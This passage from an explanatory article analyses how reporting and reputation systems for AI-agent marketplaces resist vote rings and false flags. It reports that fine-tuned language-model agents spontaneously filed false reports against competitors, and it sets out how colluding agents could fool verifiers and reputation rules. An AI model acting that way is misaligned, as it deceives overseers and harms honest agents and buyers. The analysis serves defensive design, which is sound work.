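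To filter out bad raters, Community Notes ignores anyone whose ratings agree with the final verdict less than two thirds of the time. This worked well while bad raters were fairly few, but when they reached about 12% of all raters, they began to change the verdicts. Their ratings then agreed with the verdicts, so the filter no longer removed them.

Cairn's pooled ratings stayed reliable until slanderers made up nearly half of the population. Community Notes probably fails at a smaller share, because a note needs to reach a high rating threshold before it appears, so a modest number of bad ratings can keep it hidden.

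The exact percentages may not apply to agents, because they depend on X's pattern of ratings and on political opinions, which have no obvious counterpart when a program rates a balance sheet. The filter's failure is more general, because any system that judges reporters by whether they agree with the consensus becomes unreliable once a ring can shift that consensus.

Agents can also create raters more cheaply than people can. The ERC-8004 registry on Base had 3,073 reviewers in May. An attacker would need 419 new wallets to make up 12% of the total, and ten ratings from each would cost about $11 at the median fee. (Base doesn't use the Community Notes algorithm, and 91% of its reviewers already looked coordinated.)

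Agents' clearest advantage is speed. Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours before a note appears on X, while a program could file a flag seconds after a bad call. But a ring could file false flags just as quickly, and part of the 26-hour delay is spent collecting enough ratings.

Volunteers also lose interest. The share of note writers still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024, and writers whose notes never appear are more likely to stop. The owner of an AI agent may similarly stop paying for its reports if they have no effect.

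### Few reports or many

In the market of 1,000 agents described earlier, each agent handles 200 calls a day from different customers. If 5% of harmed customers report, a malicious agent gets three reports a day. If one in 1,000 customers also reports an honest agent by mistake, each honest agent gets an average of 0.2 reports a day. If the system counts reports forever, the average honest agent reaches four reports after 20 days. The system therefore has to count only recent reports.

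The table assumes that the system starts a new count each day and hides any agent that reaches the threshold. For malicious agents, the table leaves out mistaken reports. Including them would shorten the delay slightly.

| Reports needed in a day | Harmful calls per malicious agent if 5% of victims report | Harmful calls if 0.5% of victims report | Honest agents hidden by mistake each day |
|---|---|---|---|
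| 1 | 63 | 230 | 178 |
| 2 | 75 | 1,600 | 17 |
| 3 | 104 | 17,000 | 1 |
| 4 | 170 | 226,000 | 0.06 |

More reporting by victims helps more than any choice of threshold. When 5% of victims report, waiting for three reports is a good tradeoff. It allows 41 more harmful calls per malicious agent than acting on the first report, but prevents 177 wrongful removals a day. The same rule is almost useless when only 0.5% report, because a malicious agent collects 0.3 reports a day, hardly more than the 0.2 for an honest one. A system that counts reports would need months to tell the two apart.

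A fixed number of reports also penalises popular agents. An honest agent with 2,000 calls a day would collect an average of two mistaken reports a day and reach three on about a third of days. Dividing reports by calls would correct this, but a ring could then hide real complaints among thousands of fake calls between its members.

The table covers only honest mistakes. A ring with four accounts can meet any of these thresholds on the first day.

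### Holds and appeals

A temporary hold harms an honest agent much less than a ban, so it can be worth using on weaker evidence. Suppose the system hides the agent in the delay example for a day after a flag that has a 27% chance of being correct. On average, this prevents 16 harmful calls and blocks 184 good ones. The hold is worthwhile if the harm a customer suffers from a harmful call is more than about 11 times the value of a good call. With three reports out of ten and a 64% chance that the flag is correct, the harm needs to be only about 4 times that value.

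A stolen password does enough harm to exceed either ratio easily, but a dull summary does not. The calculation also assumes that customers of a hidden agent get no service. If they can switch to an equally good agent, they lose almost nothing and the hidden agent bears most of the loss, which makes hiding a competitor attractive to a vote ring.

A cap on daily calls is even milder. If a flagged agent can take only 20 calls a day, a malicious one does six harmful jobs instead of 60, and customers keep producing evidence about it. An honest agent can use those 20 calls to show that the flag was wrong, which it couldn't do if it were hidden.

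OpenClaw uses several reversible measures on ClawHub. Moderators can lift a hold when they confirm a mistake, and owners of blocked skills can download the scan results, fix the problem and publish a new version. Banned users can appeal through a form. When a publisher's overall record looks bad enough for a ban, the system may first send a warning and act only if a scan after the deadline still finds the same problem. Each measure protects honest publishers, but the warning also gives malicious publishers more time, and they can learn from the scan results what to hide.

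Appeals require someone to examine the evidence, but this need not cost much. *Context Matters* used a language model to examine 3,000 skills and the projects they came from for about $24. That is less than a cent per skill, but close to the price of a typical x402 purchase. Hard cases need human reviewers. In *MalSkills*, two researchers reviewed all 620 flagged skills, and a third settled their disagreements.

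It is difficult to judge how careful a marketplace's own reviews are. Registries removed all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported, which could mean that they checked each report and agreed with it, or that they deleted whatever was reported without checking. The researchers assume the former and treat the removals as independent confirmation that their flags were correct.

Reversing a false flag doesn't stop a ring from filing another. If a review takes two days and four reports hide an agent, a ring can keep a competitor hidden all year by using four new accounts every two days, or 730 in total. The marketplace could protect an agent from automatic holds for a while after a review clears it. But then the five finance agents could file false flags against one of their own, wait for the review to clear it, and have it start cheating while the protection lasts.

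## How can a system check the agents that file flags?

A system can check agents that file flags against evidence that a vote ring doesn't control, such as an audit of the accused agent, a buyer's own experience, or reports from other agents if most of them are honest. Each can limit the harm from false flags, but only as long as it is accurate.

Many systems trust flags from agents with high reputation scores instead of checking them against what the accused agent did. *Reporter credibility*, the weight a system gives to an agent's flags, is then the same score that a vote ring inflates.

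### Checking a flag before acting on it

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let language-model agents compete and report one another for breaking rules. In one simulation, agents post advertisements and compete for votes from 64 simulated users. In another, pairs of chatbots answer the same request, and simulated users pick the better answer. In the third, agents fish in a shared lake, where overfishing can wipe out the stock. If the system removes an agent, that agent earns nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

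Half of the agents in each run were bad. The researchers made some by fine-tuning a model on bad advice and insecure code, both unrelated to reporting. They made others by telling the model to win at all costs. In some versions, they also hinted at misusing reports or ordered the model to do so.

At first, any report removed its target immediately. The fine-tuned agents began to file false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained them to. In the advertising and chatbot simulations, reports removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the same agents filed mostly accurate reports, probably because a competitor that overfishes leaves fewer fish for everyone else.

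Ye and Steinhardt then tried four stricter rules:

- *Checked* has a small language model, the verifier, read the accused agent's recent actions and the reporter's stated reason. The system removes the agent only if the verifier is confident that it broke a rule.
- *Backfire* also removes the reporter if the verifier rejects the report.
- *RepVote* gives each reporter a credibility score, which decides whether its report triggers a check.
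- *EscRepVote* works like RepVote but punishes false reports more heavily each time.

The last two calculate credibility as

(2 + correct reports) / (3 + correct reports + penalty)

A new reporter therefore starts with a credibility of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's credibility to a suspicion total for the accused agent. The verifier runs a check when that total reaches 2/3, so a new reporter can trigger one alone. The result changes the credibility of every reporter that contributed, and the suspicion total resets to zero.

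RepVote's credibility formula uses the number of false reports as the penalty. One correct report raises a newcomer's credibility to 3/4, and one false report lowers it to 1/2. A newcomer whose credibility has fallen to 1/2 needs another reporter's support to trigger a check. The formula doesn't include endorsements, so members of a ring can't raise their credibility by endorsing each other.

### How often a reporter can lie

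RepVote lets a reporter mix lies with correct reports and keep its influence. EscRepVote makes this harder by counting the first false report as 3, the next as 6, the next as 9, and so on. Ye and Steinhardt also analyse an intermediate rule that counts every false report as 3.

| | RepVote | Every lie counts as 3 | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility after one false report | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
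| After two | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| After three | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Share of lies a reporter can sustain | Under 1/3 | Under 1/7 | None |
| Most lies in 300 reports | 100 | 42 | 9 |

The last two rows are for a reporter that wants to keep its credibility at 2/3 or higher. In *N* reports, it can tell roughly *N*/3 lies under RepVote, *N*/7 under the intermediate rule and √(*N*/3) under EscRepVote. To tell ten lies under EscRepVote and stay at that level, a reporter needs 330 correct reports.

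The proposition covers one reporter acting alone. A ring could manufacture correct reports by creating throwaway agents that openly break a rule and having its members report them. It could also abandon a discredited reporter and register a new one, which would start at 2/3 again. The simulations don't test re-registering because no agent could rejoin.

EscRepVote also penalizes honest mistakes. Under the formula, any reporter that is wrong at a steady rate eventually loses all its credibility. An honest agent that gets 5% of its reports wrong has a credibility of 0.68 after 100 reports, 0.54 after 200 and 0.20 after 1,000. The agents that report most therefore lose the most influence, even if they are no less accurate than the others.

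This happens much faster when misconduct is rare, because most of an honest detector's flags may then be wrong. A detector with 3 correct flags out of 11 would have a credibility of 0.04. A system could stop counting old mistakes, but liars would regain credibility in the same way.

### What the experiments found

Ye and Steinhardt measured how well each rule removed bad agents without removing good ones. They plotted the share of bad agents removed against the share of good agents removed, then divided the area under the curve by the area that random removal would give. A score of 1 is no better than chance, and higher scores are better. They tested every rule with four kinds of bad agent in each of the three simulations, 12 settings in all.

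| Rule | Advertising, fine-tuned | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Fishing, fine-tuned | Worst of 12 | Best of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 | 4.47 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. Its advantage is reliability, since other rules scored higher in some settings but much worse in others. Backfire did extremely well when bad agents had orders to lie, because each rejected lie removed a liar. Against fine-tuned chatbots it did worse than chance, because it also removes good agents that make an honest mistake.

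Small differences in the table mean little. In a separate test with four runs per setting, one result was 3.13 with EscRepVote's penalty factor set to 3, 6.61 at 5, and 3.64 at 7. Ye and Steinhardt attribute such jumps to random variation between runs.

The verifier processed less text with EscRepVote than with Checked in 8 of the 12 settings, by up to 37%, because discredited reporters trigger fewer checks. In the other four settings, it processed up to 71% more with EscRepVote.

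All these rules depend on the verifier. Ye and Steinhardt used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters so that checks would take little compute, and they did not test attacks on it. If the verifier wrongly confirms 5% of false reports, independently each time, fourteen new accounts that accuse the same honest agent one after another have a 51% chance of removing it. The verifier also reads the reporter's reason, so a colluder can keep rewording an accusation until one version is confirmed, and each confirmation makes the colluder more credible.

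A larger model judged which agents had really broken a rule, but even its verdicts were imperfect. They matched those of a more expensive judge on 81–89% of agents. Both judges could read everything relevant in the simulation, whereas a verifier in a real market may have a finance agent's balance sheet but not the company's accounts.

### Influence earned from one user's feedback

A system can use a buyer's own experience in place of the verifier. *The influence limiter* (Resnick and Sami, 2007) presents a method for systems that predict whether a particular user will like an item. Raters submit their opinions in turn, and each can move the prediction. When the user reports whether they liked the item, the system credits raters that improved the prediction and debits those that made it worse.

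Suppose the system measures squared error and predicts a 50% chance that a buyer will be satisfied, and a rater raises this to 60%. If the buyer is satisfied, the rater has reduced the error from 0.25 to 0.16 and gains 0.09 in credit. If the buyer is dissatisfied, the rater has increased the error from 0.25 to 0.36 and loses 0.11. Raters with more credit can move later predictions further, and praise from other raters does not add to their credit.

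*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, a letter by Resnick and Sami, outlines a way to cap the harm a rater can do at the good it has already done plus a small starting allowance, *c*/*n*. Here *n* is the number of fake raters the system must withstand, and *c* is a constant. A rater can build up credit and then use it to lie, but its overall effect is never worse than −*c*/*n*, so all *n* fakes together can do at most *c* more harm than good.

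Honest newcomers get the same tiny allowance, so their first ratings hardly count. According to a research summary by IGERT, a US graduate training programme, Resnick and Sami proved in 2008 that any recommender that withstands *n* fakes must, in the worst case, discard about log *n* of information from each genuine rater. Withstanding a million fakes therefore means discarding only twice as much information as withstanding a thousand.

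*DSybil*, by Yu, Shi and colleagues, also learns from one user's verdicts, but it recommends items instead of predicting ratings. Other identities vote for items they consider good, and DSybil keeps a private trust score for each voter, starting at zero. Let the threshold for a trusted item be 1. One round then works as follows:

1. If the voters for some item have a combined trust of at least 1, DSybil recommends that item. Otherwise it picks an item at random.
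2. If the user dislikes the item, DSybil halves the trust of everyone who voted for it.
3. If the user likes an item that DSybil picked at random, voters with no trust share 0.5 between them. DSybil then doubles the trust of everyone who voted for the item.
4. If the user likes an item that was already above the threshold, nobody gains trust.

Step 4 stops fake identities from collecting trust by voting for items that DSybil would have recommended anyway. Doubling lets honest voters overcome large numbers of fakes. If a million fakes vote for the same good item, an honest voter's share of the 0.5 is only about half a millionth, but it reaches 1 after 21 doublings. With a thousand times as many fakes, it would take only about ten more doublings.

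The total number of bad recommendations therefore grows with *D* log *M*. *D* is the number of honest voters with tastes like the user's who have together voted for a large share of the good items, and *M* is the largest number of fake voters on any item. Yu and colleagues prove that no algorithm in this setting can do better by more than a constant factor, even if it also uses negative votes, so DSybil doesn't collect flags.

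For example, suppose half of all items are good and five like-minded voters cover 60% of the good ones. If each item has 1,000 honest voters and 1,000 fake ones, the proven limit is an average of 433 bad recommendations in total. With ten billion fake voters per item, the limit rises to 1,200. Both limits are high for a buyer that makes only a few hundred purchases.

In an evaluation based on a year of Digg votes, about 12% of DSybil's recommendations were bad when each item had votes from ten billion fake voters and an average of 1,239 honest ones. This fell to 6% if the user had used DSybil for a day before the attack, and to 4% after a month. SumUp also uses feedback from a trusted user, but Yu and colleagues point out that it has no proven limit on the user's total loss.

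Both methods need a user that can recognise a bad result and stays long enough to teach the system. They also have to start again for each user, unless users trust one another's verdicts. Unlike a news story, an agent can start cheating the day after a voter recommends it. DSybil would then halve the trust it assigns to honest voters who had described the agent correctly.

In *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, Christiano (2016) proved that, under his protocol, the worst-case loss per user grows more slowly than the number of interactions and doesn't depend on the number of users. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, so groups with incompatible preferences can share one system.

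### Paying for reports

Victims often have no reason to file a flag, and a payment can give them one. But paying the same amount for every flag also rewards false ones. In *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*, Jurca and Faltings make the payment depend on what other customers report.

Their example is a plumber whose reputation predicts good work 75% of the time. A client who gets good work expects the next client to be satisfied with a probability of 87%. After bad work, that drops to 39%. The system pays $1.54 for a positive report and $2.62 for a negative one, but only if the report matches another client's. If the other client is honest, the expected payments are:

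| | Client reports good work | Client reports bad work |
|---|---|---|
| The work was good | $1.34 | $0.34 |
| The work was bad | $0.60 | $1.60 |

In both cases, a client earns a dollar more by reporting truthfully, and an honest client earns $1.40 on average. However, if all clients agree to always report that the work was bad, their reports match and each earns $2.62, so the scheme would pay a ring more for false reports than for honest ones.

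Comparing each report with several others removes the reward for clients who all agree to file the same report. In a version with four clients, a negative report earns $12.37 only if exactly one of the other three reports is positive. A positive report earns $6.29 only if exactly two of the others are positive, so four identical reports earn nothing.

But a person who controls all four accounts can file three positive reports and one negative, whatever the plumber did. Each positive report then has exactly two other positive ones beside it, so the accounts earn $18.87 between them. Four honest reports would earn about $7.29 on average. (Four independent clients might not agree to this, because the one who files the negative report gets almost nothing.)

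Jurca and Faltings prove that if all reporters can coordinate beforehand, some stable combination of lies always exists. A payment rule that only compares reports with one another can test whether they are consistent, but a group that writes all the reports can make false ones consistent.

The scheme therefore needs honest reporters outside the group. If colluders can't share money, payments can make honesty each colluder's best choice whatever its partners do, but only if colluders make up at most half of the reporters. In 5,000 randomly generated examples, the cost rose exponentially once colluders exceeded about a third of the reporters.

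When one party owns all the fake accounts, Jurca and Faltings require only that the group submit the right number of positive and negative reports overall, even if individual accounts lie. Payments that achieve this usually existed even with only one honest reporter outside the group, but their cost rose exponentially once the group made up more than half of the reporters.

These results also hold only if the system knows how often good and bad plumbers satisfy their clients. The extra payment for honesty must also exceed whatever else an agent could gain by lying. In the simple scheme, giving honesty a $1 advantage costs the system $1.40 per report. If removing a competitor is worth $100 to the finance agents, the system would have to pay about $140 for each honest report, which is far too much in a market of one-cent purchases.

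### Hiding the votes

A panel of agents can also decide whether a claim is correct, if its members judge it independently. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a system in which agents vote on which items to accept into a shared knowledge base. Nobody can see the votes until voting ends. Each vote counts in proportion to the voter's reputation, which combines its past record with an EigenTrust score.

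Johnson tested it with 100 scripted agents, not language models. In the moderate scenario, 40% of the agents voted honestly, and the rest included malicious agents, lazy ones that approved everything, and "sycophants" that copied the voter with the highest reputation. In the stress scenario, 25% were honest. Five agents reviewed each item, and half of the items were good. Precision here means the share of accepted items that were good.

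| | Moderate | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Without hidden votes | 0.744 | 0.721 |
| Without reputation weights | 0.794 | 0.738 |
| Without discussion before the vote | 0.825 | 0.803 |
| Without a cap on reputation gains | 0.838 | 0.815 |
| Without sanctions | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Simple majority vote | 0.791 | 0.740 |

Hiding the votes helped most, adding 8.2 points in the moderate scenario and 8.6 under stress. Without hidden votes, the system did worse than a simple majority vote. Reputation weights added 3.2 and 6.9 points. Discussion made no significant difference, but the simulation modeled it only as a boost to participants' accuracy. The cap on reputation gains slightly reduced precision but distributed reputation more equally.

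The sanctions made no difference because the simulation never triggered them, and no agent reached the limit on disputes. Neither mechanism has any evidence behind it yet. (Johnson's tables nevertheless show that 3.3% and 6.8% of honest or malfunctioning agents received sanctions by mistake. This contradicts the text, so those figures are unusable.)

Hidden votes prevent copying, but a ring can agree on its votes in advance. The reputation rule would then help the ring, because it counts a vote as correct if it matches the weighted majority. Johnson's scripts do not describe any group that plans its votes this way.

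Suppose three colluders and two honest agents, each with a starting reputation of 1/2, review a bad item. The colluders accept it and the honest agents reject it. Under Johnson's formula, before applying the EigenTrust score and limits on weight, each colluder's reputation rises to 2/3 and each honest agent's falls to 1/3. After a second such vote, the reputations are 3/4 and 1/4. The colluders' share of the voting weight has grown from 60% to 82%, and the system has recorded their votes as correct both times.

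Johnson acknowledges this circularity. He argues that honest agents end up with higher reputations, but he assumes that they already hold most of the voting weight. An honest majority can therefore sustain itself, but so can a dishonest one. A successful dispute penalises everyone who approved a bad item, but another panel of agents decides the dispute by the same kind of vote.

### What each method takes on trust

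| Method | What has to be true | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|
| EscRepVote | A verifier can recognise misconduct | About √(*N*/3) lies in *N* reports by one identity |
| Influence limiter | One user judges results correctly | Total net harm of *c* from *n* fakes |
| DSybil | One user judges results correctly, and a few honest voters share its taste | Bad recommendations grow with the logarithm of the number of fakes |
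| Feedback payments | Enough reporters outside the ring are honest | Honesty is each colluder's best choice if at most half collude |
| Hidden votes with reputation weights | Honest agents hold most of the voting weight | None |

A mostly honest population is the hardest of these conditions to guarantee when identities are easy to create. Relying on the buyer's own verdict avoids that problem but doesn't help with a first purchase.

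An audit can also protect newcomers, and it needn't be expensive. Examining a skill cost 0.8 cents in *Context Matters*. At that price, checking one flag for every thousand one-cent purchases would cost less than 0.1% of sales. The cost is harder to control if a ring files flags just to use up the audit budget. Checking 100,000 false flags would cost the operator $800, while filing them at the median fee for a rating on Base would cost the ring about $270. EscRepVote soon ignores a reporter that files false flags, but the ring could keep filing them from new accounts.

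Both the buyer and the verifier can fail to detect an invented balance sheet. If the buyer doesn't notice the false figures, it reports a good result, and DSybil may double the trust it assigns to the ring members that recommended the seller. If an honest competitor flags the seller, a verifier without access to the company's accounts may reject the flag. Under EscRepVote, that rejection would lower the competitor's credibility from 2/3 to 1/3 if it had never filed a flag before.
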